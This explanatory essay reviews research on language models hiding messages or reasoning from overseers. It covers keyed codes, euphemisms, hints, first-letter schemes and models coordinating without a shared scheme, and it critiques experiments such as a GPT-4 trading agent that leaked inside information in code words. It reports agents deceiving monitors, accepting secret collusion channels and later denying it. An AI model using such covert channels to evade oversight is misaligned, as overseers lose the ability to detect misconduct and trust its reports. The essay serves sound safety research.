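# Telling hidden codes from euphemism and overseer failure in AI collusion experiments

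## What counts as a hidden message, and what else can fool an overseer

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that an onlooker does not notice the message. Encryption hides what a message says but not that it exists. Since about 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, can use steganography to pass a secret to another model, or to themselves at a later step, in text that an overseer reads and approves. The overseer may be a person, a simple program or another model. Developers rely on this kind of reading to catch misbehaviour, particularly in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

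Several experiments report that models got a secret past the overseer, which can happen for different reasons. The sender may have used a code that nobody but the receiver could read, or a synonym that the overseer did not know. The overseer may also have been a word filter that almost any rewording gets past. A more capable overseer would know the synonym and would not be a word filter, but it might do no better against a real code.

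### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, posed the standard scenario for hidden messages in 1983. In the version retold in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), two prison inmates, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can communicate only over a channel that the warden watches. If the warden detects an encrypted message or a code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption alone is therefore useless to them, because the warden would see that they had something to hide.

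Simmons had arms control in mind. According to Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles there were but not where they were. The host country would want to read everything the sensor sent. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained why reading might not be enough. Suppose that every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same expected text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds only the approved message. But the sender chose between the two forms, and a receiver who knows what the choice stands for learns one bit, a yes or a no. The host misses this bit without making any mistake, because the decrypted text is the same either way.

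Ordinary language offers choices of this sort in nearly every sentence. Suppose two AI agents are involved in a public tender. The sender works for a city purchasing office and knows one secret bit of information, whether a rival firm has bid for a contract. The receiver prepares a supplier's bid and would do best to price low if there is a rival and high if there is none. The sender may write routine notices about dates and opening hours but must not reveal whether a rival has bid. An overseer reads each notice before it goes out.

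### The classical definition

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent texts follow one probability distribution, P_C, and texts with hidden messages follow another, P_S. A scheme is secure to within ε if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) · log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] < ε,

where the sum runs over every possible text x. In words: compare how likely an innocent sender is to write a given text with how likely a hiding sender is to write it, take the logarithm of the ratio, and average over innocent texts. The result, called relative entropy or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how many bits of evidence an average text gives the warden. When it is small the warden has little to go on, however much computing power is available.

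Suppose the purchasing office normally ends nine notices in ten with "Kind regards" and one in ten with "Best wishes". A sender using a code writes "Kind regards" when a rival has bid and "Best wishes" when none has, and each happens half the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits per notice. Over twenty independent notices from an innocent office, that adds up to 10.6 bits, or odds of roughly 1,500 to one that the office is not using the code. A warden can therefore tell the coded notices from the innocent ones by counting sign-offs, without knowing what they mean. If the office had always used both endings equally often, the divergence would be zero and the warden couldn't detect the code by counting.

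Cachin calls zero divergence perfect security. The two distributions are then identical, so no test on the text can help a warden do better than guessing.

A warden who knows the sign-off convention can still read the secret. As Anderson notes, the field usually assumes that the warden knows the method, so secrecy has to rest on a key. The key could be a shared list of coin flips. On heads the two endings keep their meanings, and on tails they swap. To a warden who knows this rule but lacks the list, the endings are as random as fair coin tosses, whatever the secret is. In any scheme where the receiver decodes using only the text and public knowledge, the warden can run the same procedure and get the same result, whether that is an intelligible message or noise.

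A key is not strictly necessary for hiding the presence of a message. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) describes perfectly secure schemes that use no key. The warden can extract the hidden bits but cannot tell whether they are a message or random noise. This works only if the message already looks like random noise before it is hidden, and making an ordinary message look that way normally takes encryption, which requires a key. So a receiver who wants to learn something meaningful that the warden cannot learn will still need to hold something that the warden does not.

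Two language models do not need a formal key to hide messages from an overseer. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) point out that the sender and receiver must agree on the possible messages and how to encode and decode them, but may manage this without any prior exchange if one choice is obvious to both. Such an agreement is weaker than it looks when the models are copies of each other, because a third copy working as overseer may well think of the same convention. A history of earlier exchanges that the overseer has not seen is a better substitute for a key.

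### Why the definition fits language models badly

Hopper and colleagues replaced Cachin's all-powerful warden with one of limited computing power. This warden can draw any number of samples of innocent text. It then queries a source that is either the hiding sender or the innocent channel, and guesses which. Its advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "hiding" in the two cases. Hopper and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), there are schemes against which no warden with limited computing power gains more than a negligible advantage.

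The proof requires a sender who can draw fresh samples of innocent text at will, and Hopper and colleagues call this sampler the weakest point of their constructions. Language models can now serve as that sampler. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that hide messages in a model's output without changing its word probabilities at all. They work when sender and receiver share the model, the prompt and a key. Perfect concealment in machine-written text is therefore possible in principle, at least where a purpose-built program controls how the words are sampled.

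Researchers who study what a model does spontaneously face a harder problem. The classical test requires a known distribution of innocent text, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) explicitly assumes that the sender, receiver and adversary all know it. Nobody has such a distribution for a language model's reasoning. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) call the attempt to build one circular, because researchers would already need to know which samples hide something in order to collect innocent ones. Normal reasoning also varies with the model and its training, so samples from one model may not represent another's normal reasoning.

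An overseer also cannot rely on whether a text looks strange, because odd wording may be a harmless by-product of training and a text with a hidden message may read normally. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much more a text helps the receiver than it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that lacks the code. They call this difference the steganographic gap.

### Five ways to pass one bit

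Comparing readers also helps clarify what an experiment has found. Here are five pairs of notices the purchasing agent might send, all carrying the same bit.

| Kind | If a rival has bid | If no rival has bid |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | "The office opens at nine. Kind regards" | "The office opens at nine. Best wishes" |
| Euphemism | "Expect company on Thursday" | "Expect a quiet Thursday" |
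| Semantic hint | "Do check your figures with great care" | "Your usual figures will do" |
| Overseer exploitation | "Another firm has made an offer" | "No other firm has made an offer" |
| Ciphered text | "Ref: QXV TLM" | "Ref: BNO RKE" |

A private code is a link between wording and meaning that the sender and receiver share and other capable readers lack. Even an intelligent outsider would see the two sign-offs only as polite endings. Requiring a fixed sign-off would stop this code, and so would having the overseer rewrite each notice in its own words. An overseer that later learned who had bid could also find the pattern by comparing sign-offs with outcomes across enough notices.

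"Company" is a euphemism. Anyone who knows how people in the bidding trade talk would understand it, but an overseer that took it to mean visitors would let it through. The overseer needs to learn how the trade uses the word, but there is no secret agreement about its meaning to discover.

The advice about figures contains no suspicious words, but it is a semantic hint. A reader who asks whether it sounds as if there is a rival will probably answer correctly. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) uses the term "dog-whistling" for legible text that gets past a monitor by conveying a sentiment. An overseer that checks only for forbidden statements will approve such a notice, but one that asks whether it suggests a rival will not. A rule limiting notices to dates and hours would prevent such hints.

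In the tender case, "Another firm has made an offer" is a plain disclosure. It would get past a filter that blocks only the words "rival" and "bid", but almost any overseer that understands English would catch it. Getting past such a filter is overseer exploitation, which means success that depends on a specific flaw in the overseer. Real experiments have used overseers not much better than this filter. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a model's reasoning against a list of exact forbidden strings.

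When the reference line is written in cipher, only a good codebreaker or someone with the key can read it, but anyone can see that it is not English. An overseer that blocks any text it cannot understand will stop the message. Whether such text counts as steganography is disputed. Karpov requires the act of hiding to be hidden too, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) excludes the mere reuse of words in a constructed language.

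An overseer can also wrongly approve something when there is no hidden message. Karpov describes models that persuade a monitor with made-up justifications, and calls this gaslighting. The justifications deceive the overseer but contain nothing for a receiver to decode.

The five kinds overlap. A euphemism that gets past a word filter is also a case of overseer exploitation, and one that very few people know is close to being a private code. Each label also depends on the reader, including what they know and how much effort they put in. A procurement officer would understand "Expect company", but a newcomer would not. In Karpov's tests, models wrote ordinary-looking answers in which the initial letters of sentences stood for digits. When each hidden number had a single digit, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor that had not been told the method caught only about one in a hundred of Claude Opus 4.5's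 answers. Someone who knew the scheme could have decoded them letter by letter. Anwar and colleagues found that a sentinel worked out a model's codewords more often when they let it reason for longer.

### Why a penalty favours disguise

None of this requires a model that wants to deceive anyone. Motwani and colleagues give a short argument from incentives. Split an agent's total reward into a task part g and a part h that reflects the rules, and consider three strategies: behaving honestly, colluding openly and colluding in secret. If collusion of either sort improves the task score, and the overseer punishes only the collusion it catches, then

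- g(secret) = g(open) > g(honest), and
- h(secret) = h(honest) > h(open).

Adding the two parts ranks secret collusion above both honesty and open collusion. Motwani and colleagues also rank honesty above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty outweighs the gain from colluding. Secret collusion ranks first even without that assumption.

Suppose that both agents in the tender earn 10 points when the receiver knows whether there is a rival, and 6 on average when it has to guess. The overseer deducts 20 for a disclosure it detects. Honest agents, who don't disclose, then earn 6 on average, while a detected disclosure earns −10 and an undetected one earns 10. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, would push the agents towards disguising their disclosures if the disguise never failed. If the overseer catches a fraction p of disguised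 disclosures, disguise earns 10 − 20p on average, which is less than the honest 6 once p exceeds one fifth.

The incentive does not determine which disguise the agents will use. They earn the same 10 points for the sign-off, the euphemism, the hint or the unfiltered synonym if this particular overseer approves it, so training may well stop at whichever is easiest to find. An experiment in which a model hides things under penalty confirms that the penalty creates pressure to hide, but does not yet show that the model invented a code.

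A model may also be unable to respond to the pressure. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, note that nobody has yet observed a production model reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. They suggest this may be because current training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have too little control over it, or the skill is hard to learn.

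### Three questions for every experiment

One test for a private code is to give the same text to a capable outsider who lacks the code and see whether it recovers the secret more often than chance. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) did this by removing the receiver's history of earlier exchanges, which left it close to guessing. If the outsider succeeds, the signal is not a private code with respect to that reader, and the next step is to find out why the overseer missed it. The overseer may have lacked some knowledge, had the wrong instructions, or been unable to read the text in any useful sense. If the outsider fails, the signal may still be readable without the code. A weak model may miss a hint that a stronger one would catch, and a strong model may miss it too if nobody tells it what the secret is about.

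A paraphrase test checks whether a signal survives rewording. Anderson tells of an American postal censor in the Second World War who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply came back: "is father dead or deceased?" The two phrases mean the same thing, so the question made sense only if the choice of word had carried something else. A paraphrase test applies the censor's trick deliberately. Rewriting the notice should remove a code hidden in the wording of the sign-off but preserve a hint conveyed by the notice's meaning.

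Whether a signal survives rewording doesn't settle whether it was a hidden code. Sender and receiver could agree that a notice mentioning parking means a rival, and a faithful rewording would keep the mention of parking. Anwar and colleagues point to published schemes that resist paraphrase. A clumsy rewording can also destroy a signal that was never private, by flattening the tone that carried a hint or by turning "company" into "visitors".

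One test of a hidden message is whether the receiver acts on it, since an analyst who searches enough text will find patterns that no agent uses. To check this directly, an experimenter can give the receiver the notice written for the opposite case, change nothing else, and see whether the receiver's price follows the notice. When the receiver is the same model later in its own reasoning, the experimenter can corrupt one hidden value and see whether the error carries through to the answer.

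Asking this question has already overturned some apparent successes. Schulz and colleagues asked leading models to carry out a step-by-step calculation hidden inside an answer on another subject. The first few hidden values were usually right, but the rest were no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had worked out the early steps internally and then merely written them down. No model reached a higher final accuracy with covert encoding than with no written reasoning. A decoder could recover values from the text, but there was no sign that the models used them. When the cover task was instead to list ways of packing a bag, which leaves many arbitrary choices open, GPT-5.5 answered 92 per cent of the hidden problems correctly, against 46 per cent without written reasoning.

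Even a rise in accuracy can be misleading evidence of hidden reasoning, because writing more text of any kind may let a model do more computation. Karpov therefore added a comparison in which models wrote 400 full stops before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops that it did not solve with undetected hidden reasoning, and there were no problems where only undetected hidden reasoning worked.

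## Colour and age hints in early training experiments

In 2023, two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether rewards alone would lead a language model to invent a code for a single bit. In *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) had already shown that models could use a code they were given, by teaching them to write their reasoning in a set encoding, which improved their performance. The follow-up, *Some negative steganography results* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), describes two experiments that supplied no encoding, both of which failed.

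### Red and blue reviews

Roger's sender was GPT-2-large, an early language model. It received a randomly chosen colour, red or blue, and the opening of a film review, then wrote the rest. The receiver was a classifier, a separate program that received the review without the colour and guessed the colour. The sender earned a reward when the guess was right, and the classifier kept training on the newest reviews to pick up any pattern in them. Over 200 training steps, the classifier never did better than 50 per cent, the score expected from chance.

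The signal did not have to be hidden in this set-up. There was no overseer, and a review containing the word "red" could have earned the reward. The training penalised text that strayed too far from ordinary reviews, but loosening the penalty made no difference. The model failed to find even an open signal, so the result provides little evidence about how hard it is to hide one.

Two controls showed that the training could change the models' behaviour. When Roger rewarded positive reviews instead, the model quickly wrote more of them. In the other, Roger sometimes added colour-related words that matched the label to the reviews used for initial training. The sender then learned to use those words more often, and the classifier learned to rely on them.

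A little algebra shows why an existing association helps so much. Suppose the sender writes "film" rather than "movie" with probability a when the colour is red and b when it is blue. The receiver guesses red with probability c on seeing "film" and d on seeing "movie". The receiver is then right with probability

½ + ½(a − b)(c − d).

If the sender's word does not depend on the colour, a equals b and no way of guessing beats chance. If the guess does not depend on the word, c equals d and no way of writing beats chance. A new pair starts close to both conditions. A random difference of 0.02 between a and b, and another between c and d, raises accuracy from 50 to 50.02 per cent, which is too small a change to notice in a batch of 128 reviews. Planting colour words makes a differ from b at the outset. The classifier can then learn to guess the colour from the word, and once it has, the sender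 gains by exaggerating the difference.

Roger compares the task to XOR, a function whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ. Neural networks can learn XOR, but they learn simpler relationships much more easily. When the reward is for positive reviews, cheerful wording always raises the reward, whereas "film" raises it only when it goes with the right colour.

### Users over and under 40

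Greenblatt used a more capable sender, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and added an overseer. The sender received a user's request, along with whether the user was over or under 40, and answered the request. Greenblatt trained another copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo to predict the age group from the request and the answer.

OpenAI did not offer reinforcement learning on this model, so Greenblatt approximated it by keeping only the answers for which the receiver had guessed correctly and GPT-4-Turbo, the overseer, saw no obvious hint about age. Greenblatt then trained the sender on those answers and repeated the process. Performance levelled off after six rounds, and the receiver's accuracy was never significantly above 50 per cent. When the overseer's judgement was not used to select answers, the sender learned to give obvious hints often, and the receiver's accuracy rose above 70 per cent.

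For example, an answer that recommended exercises for ageing joints would be a semantic hint. The control shows that selection could strengthen existing links in the language between a person's age and what one would say to them. When those links were ruled out, the sender did not develop an arbitrary one instead. However, selection is a poor way to find an arbitrary link, because a receiver with no code to read is still right half the time. The selected answers were just those for which the receiver had guessed correctly by luck, so training on them taught the sender nothing about age.

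### The missing control

A commenter on the post thought it implausible that a model as capable as GPT-3.5 could not learn such a simple code, and suspected the training. The controls had shown that open signals could emerge, but the commenter wanted a positive control for a code, meaning a set-up in which a model does learn an arbitrary one. Researchers could then remove one ingredient at a time and see when the learning stopped. Without such a control, the failures might mean that codes are hard to learn, or only that this training could not have taught one.

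Greenblatt conceded in a reply that the selection method was quite weak and perhaps poorly tuned, and that this was probably the main problem. In the post, Roger wrote that the experiments had taken a couple of days, acknowledged having little expertise in reinforcement learning, and said that better training would very likely succeed.

In October 2024 Roger added a note that *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) had some positive results in similar set-ups, and that the learned schemes looked "very human understandable". Open signals seem to come first, but in an experiment with loan summaries, longer training made the signals more private.

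Roger (2025), in *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, then tried an easier target. A small model had to solve mathematics problems with working that a monitor would not recognise as mathematics, but the working no longer had to look innocent. The model fooled a weak monitor by adding gibberish to ordinary working, which is overseer exploitation. Roger then had the monitor pick out the most mathematical lines and judge those. After roughly 4,000 training steps, ten times as many as the gibberish trick had needed, the model had produced no working that was both illegible and useful. Roger again warned that the model was weak and that better settings might have changed the outcome.

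### Learning a code that somebody supplies

By September 2026 a model could learn to pass on values covertly with very little training if it had a scheme to follow. Schulz and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to answer mathematics questions while recording a few given values in the formatting of its words. A program decoded the values. The reward rose with the accuracy of the record and fell with the suspicion score given by a monitor, GPT-5-mini. Within about a hundred steps, or some 6,400 answers, the record was almost perfect, whereas GPT-2-large had written about 25,600 reviews without success. The monitor's average suspicion score ended at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

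The newer model is far more capable, but it also had an easier problem because it only had to learn to follow a convention, not establish one. The prompt described the scheme and gave a worked example, and the decoder could already read it. This fixes c − d at 1 in the formula above, so accuracy becomes ½ + ½(a − b), and every small improvement in the sender's writing raises it.

The monitor's approval does not make the code private because, as Schulz and colleagues note, a monitor that had the description could decode the formatting directly. A version of the monitor whose instructions mentioned hidden information approved 64 per cent of answers with this formatting, compared with 91 per cent for the version used in training, although the two read different kinds of answer.

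In another run the model designed the scheme itself. It described a way of recording values and then applied it. The experimenters gave the description to a fresh copy of the model, which used it to decode the answer. Accuracy reached 99 per cent within 140 steps. This is closer to invention, because nobody told the model which features of the text to use. But the prompt still asked for a code, and the receiver had a description of it. GPT-2-large was not asked for a code and could not tell the classifier what a word would stand for.

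In *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025), a small model learned a suggested substitution quickly and consistently, but it found a working one unprompted in only one of three final runs. *StegoBench* (2026) also measures how well models learn 18 published schemes from worked examples. Models learned two schemes based on word choice, getting about 3 per cent or less of the hidden bits wrong. They were far less reliable when a scheme depended on sentence structure or on the overall distribution of words. Small and mid-sized models often did as well as larger ones on the schemes that models could learn, so size may not fully explain the failures of 2023.

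Some models can agree on a signal without a scheme or training. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave a sender two words, told it which was the target, and had it describe both. A separate copy of the model, which was given the rules but not the sender's plan, then picked the target from the descriptions. Each pair was tested twice, with the target switched, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25 per cent of pairs.

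With no restrictions, five of the seven models scored above 90 per cent, often by writing which word was the target. Shirnin and Kudelya then told the senders to conceal the signal. A description failed if an inspector flagged it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 91.67 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 64 per cent, while the other five scored between 4.67 and 38.67 per cent.

The inspector, GPT-4o-mini, acted as a casual reader and looked only for blatant signals. In the example Shirnin and Kudelya give, the first letters of a description spell "TARGET", which anyone who checked would see. Copies of one model coordinated better than models from different families, so some of the signalling may rest on habits that copies share. However, the instructions told the senders both to coordinate and to conceal it, whereas Roger and Greenblatt had asked whether a reward would produce a code without such instructions.

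### Passing on a value and computing with it

A model that can pass on a value may still be unable to reason in secret. To test for hidden reasoning, Schulz and colleagues had the 35-billion-parameter model compute five values as it wrote, each from the one before, instead of copying them from the prompt. After 760 training steps, it recorded 69 per cent of them correctly. The first value was right, but from the third onwards the model did little better than chance. A model that got two values right and guessed the other three would average 70 per cent, which makes the result look much less like a partial success. Copied values were right in every position. When the model designed its own scheme, its accuracy on computed values stayed between 54 and 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

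Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so these failures don't show whether the model was incapable or never tried the right behaviour. Schulz and colleagues therefore also trained models to imitate finished examples. On one calculation, the 35-billion-parameter model needed 500 steps to pass on given values reliably and 10,200 to compute them in hidden form. Across the models that succeeded, hidden computation took between 2.4 and 20 times as much training as passing on a value. Several models never learned it in the time allowed.

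To test whether the successful models used their hidden values, Schulz and colleagues corrupted one value and checked whether the later ones followed it. In the 35-billion-parameter model, an error in the first value affected only 2.5 per cent of the later ones, while an error after the fourth affected 80 to 95 per cent. The model could apparently track three or four steps internally and depended on the text for any further steps. Schulz and colleagues regard this as good but inconclusive evidence, because a corrupted value puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

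Karpov found a similar divide with other models and a first-letter code. In every trial, Claude Opus 4.5 hid a given sequence of eight single digits without a mistake. Models also had to solve problems while hiding their working. An answer counted as a success if it was correct, went undetected and was one the model could not reach without the hidden working. No model succeeded on more than 11 per cent of the problems of any type, and most scored zero.

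The bag-packing task was again an exception. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter model reached perfect accuracy on computed values in about twenty steps. Schulz and colleagues then rewarded only the final answer, as ordinary training might, with the usual reduction for suspicion. The same model stayed at chance, but one about eleven times larger learned the task by step 30 and filled in the hidden intermediate values correctly, even though these were not rewarded. The prompt still supplied the scheme, and the monitor's suspicion score averaged 5.2, well above its level for innocent text.

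### An earlier success re-examined

Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) reported a small sign of hidden reasoning in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*. GPT-4.5 had to keep track of an orientation through a series of changes while answering an unrelated question. It was right about 75.5 per cent of the time when told to hide its working in either of two codes, and 72.1 per cent with no code.

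GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two showed a clear gain. But the code instructions also explained the tracking task more fully than the comparison prompt did. Adding that explanation to the comparison prompt, without asking for a code, raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of the seven models. A code based on word counts helped no model against this fairer comparison. A code based on the first letters of sentences still helped two, GPT-5-nano by 3.7 points and Qwen3-235B by 5.3 in a larger repeat.

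That remaining gain was real, but the text did not contain the hidden values. In the larger repeat, decoding the first letters of sentences recovered 10 per cent of the values for GPT-5-nano and 33 per cent for Qwen3-235B, while guessing would recover 50 per cent. Qwen3-235B also wrote about 4.5 sentences with usable first letters whether it had to track three changes or twelve.

Extra room to write did not explain the gain either. On the longest problems, Qwen3-235B scored 48.6 per cent when it wrote a full ordinary answer first, 49.9 per cent on the fairer comparison and 58.3 per cent with the first-letter instructions. Schulz and colleagues suspect that attempting the code made the models work through the task one move at a time, though they have not tested this. They could not examine GPT-4.5, but they conclude that its gain probably did not come from hidden reasoning.

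## Trading agents told that an overseer was reading

The experiments of 2023 tried to train models to invent a code. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a secret and a rule against revealing it, told it that an overseer was reading, and looked at what it wrote. They define collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and call it secret when AI agents use steganography to coordinate.

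Later papers on covert communication between models regularly cite this work, but its main case study fits the definition only loosely. It involves only one AI agent, which answers a user's question. The overseer exists only in GPT-4's instructions, and Motwani and colleagues do not report whether a real overseer would have approved the answers.

### Inside information

GPT-4 played a financial adviser working for the government. It had fictional inside information about four technology companies, including that Microsoft had lost a contract and that funds should sell its shares. It was supposed to give only general information about trading. When a user asked whether to invest in Microsoft, GPT-4 declined to give individual advice and suggested reading the company's public disclosures.

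Motwani and colleagues then added some supposed news headlines. Each paired an everyday word with a company or with buying, selling or holding, which made the list a codebook. They told GPT-4 that only it and the user could see the headlines. GPT-4 then advised the user to rethink the investment, using the everyday words paired with Microsoft and with selling. Nobody had told it to use the headlines this way, but they had no other obvious use.

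Other versions changed the rule or the overseer:

| Rule against disclosure | Headlines | Overseer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Reads the conversation | General advice |
| Yes | Yes | Reads the conversation but not the headlines | Advice against Microsoft, using code words |
| Yes | Yes | Reads the conversation; nothing about access to the headlines | General advice |
| Yes | Yes | Sees everything GPT-4 sees | General advice |
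| Yes | Yes | None mentioned | Advice to sell, in code words and then in plain English |
| No | Yes | None mentioned | Advice to sell, in code words |

Motwani and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 understood the roles of the three parties and colluded only when it knew it would not be caught. The results from the four versions with an overseer fit that conclusion. In the last version, however, GPT-4 used the code words even though it had no rule to break and nobody to hide from. The code word for Microsoft also appeared in both of the general answers it gave when it had the headlines. GPT-4 may therefore sometimes have just been repeating words from its instructions.

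The experiment had no version with the rule but neither headlines nor an overseer, so we cannot tell whether the codebook weakened the rule or whether GPT-4 would have broken it whenever nobody was watching. The evidence is also thin, because Motwani and colleagues print a single answer for each wording and give no rates. They did not see similar behaviour in other models.

### What the overseer would have needed

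Nothing in ordinary English links the code words to Microsoft or to selling, so a reader who had not seen the headlines could not work out the meanings from the language alone. The same words can be a private code to that reader and closer to a euphemism to anyone who has seen the headlines. The list of code words supposedly came from well-known news outlets, so the code was private only if the overseer did not read the news.

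An overseer could have caught the answer without the list. The user had just asked about Microsoft, so advice to rethink the investment was clearly a warning, whatever name GPT-4 used for the company. GPT-4 also put the code words in quotation marks, and they made little sense as financial advice, so a suspicious reader would have seen that something was disguised, as with ciphered text.

In another version, without headlines, Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could use talk about the weather to convey information and that the overseer would ignore such talk. GPT-4 forecast rain for areas associated with "deep blues and squares", with gloom likely around 2025. A second GPT-4, told only that it was a decoder, took this to mean that a technology company, possibly Microsoft, might face a downturn in 2025.

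An outsider had understood the message, so it was not a private code. Bad weather is a common metaphor for trouble, and the colours and shapes are a riddle about a famous logo, which makes the forecast a semantic hint. The overseer only needed to suspect a hidden meaning. Motwani and colleagues call the weather report an insecure form of steganography, but argue that an overseer that flagged such messages would raise many more false alarms. They did not measure the false alarm rate, and a weather forecast is an odd reply to a question about shares. It would be harder to flag in a conversation already about the weather.

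Messages about the weather could also carry a real private code. Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four weather sentences to four values. Senders and receivers favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms, and a receiver that had never dealt with the sender could then read every message. When the experimenters assigned the values in a conflicting order, a new receiver got every message wrong until feedback corrected it. An arbitrary order would presumably mislead an overseer too.

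### Willingness to use a code

The trading case is mainly evidence that an agent will leak a secret if someone gives it a means that seems safe. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) provides much better evidence about willingness. Zeng and Rudzicz offered players in two games a private channel to one other player, or secret strategic hints, and described both as unfair to everyone else. Each model received each offer at least 100 times, and ten of the twelve models accepted both at least 98 per cent of the time.

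Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every such offer. When Zeng and Rudzicz left out the language about unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58 per cent of the time. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance among the larger models to 16 per cent or less. Some newer models later denied having accepted when only their own public report was visible.

These players did not have to disguise their messages because the channel was private. In a card game, about 80 per cent of their messages openly shared the cards they held. The result shows willingness to collude but does not measure skill at hiding messages. Models may also decline to use a code that someone gives them. When Karpov asked models to hide numbers in ordinary answers, GPT-5.2 often began by refusing, though it then partly complied in 6 of 644 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 refused and returned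 empty responses.

### Devising a code

GPT-4 did not devise the headline code, though it invented the imagery in the weather report after a broad hint about the topic. Motwani and colleagues tested more directly whether models could invent codes in other experiments.

In one experiment, two copies of GPT-4 separately chose a coding scheme, each trying to match the other. They agreed 56 per cent of the time on the name of a simple scheme, 16 per cent on a complex procedure and 22 per cent on program code. Naming a scheme is easier than using it. In one printed answer, GPT-4 proposed a standard form of encryption that it failed to carry out in every test. It could encode and decode a message correctly with two simple ciphers, 92 per cent of the time with one and 54 per cent with the other, but both produce visibly scrambled text.

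Two copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo did learn an arbitrary code. The sender saw one of five colours and sent a person's first name, and the receiver guessed the colour from the name. After feedback and further training, three colours had their own names. Red and blue shared a name, which the receiver always read as blue. Other runs produced a different name for every colour, though not consistently. Nobody supplied this private code, so it is the kind of positive control that the 2023 experiments lacked. However, there was no cover text or overseer, so the models had to agree on a code but did not have to hide it.

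In a hiring experiment, two models each saw part of a job application and had to agree on a candidate. Their training data was biased so that everyone from one university received the same decision, but only the first model could see the university. Without an overseer, the first model passed this information to the second. When an overseer penalised signs of bias and any mention of particular universities or companies, the models changed their wording to avoid the penalty but did not learn to communicate the university covertly, even though this required sending only one bit. Motwani and colleagues report that GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and models of similar size could not do it.

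That limit no longer holds. By September 2026, Dineen and colleagues had found that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents formed codes without being given any shared knowledge. The receivers identified the secret 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The 2024 models were also far from achieving provably secure steganography. In an early talk, *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, one of the researchers said that models were unlikely to sustain such schemes without outside tools, and that restricting access to tools was a good precaution for now. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents with tools could sustain such schemes but still had difficulty agreeing on one without prior contact.

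Some later accounts overstate what the 2024 paper found. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) says it showed that language-model agents can collude in an information-theoretically undetectable way, which is Cachin's perfect security. In the 2024 paper's example of perfectly secure steganography, a purpose-built program rather than the agents hid the message, using text from GPT-2 and a shared key. In the same paper, Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the models of the time.

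### Whether overseers fall behind

The paper's most worrying claim is that, as models improve, the advantage may shift towards colluding agents even when the overseer is equally capable. The evidence comes from a hidden-word test in which the sender and receiver shared a paragraph from a Wikipedia article too recent to be in the models' training data. The sender wrote about the article's subject while hinting at an unrelated secret word. A run succeeded if the receiver found the word and the overseer, a copy of the same model without the paragraph, did not.

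| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 26% |

This rise does not establish that overseers fell behind. Suppose the receiver finds the word with probability r and the overseer with probability o, independently of each other. The success rate is then

r(1 − o).

If the receiver and overseer are always equally good at finding the word, the rate is 0 when neither can find it, 9 per cent when each finds it a tenth of the time, and 25 per cent when each finds it half the time. Overseers exactly as good as the receivers could therefore have produced almost the same table. In practice, an easy clue would help both readers, which would lower the rate, so the shared paragraph probably gave GPT-4's receiver some advantage. Testing whether that advantage grew would require separate values of r and o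 for each model.

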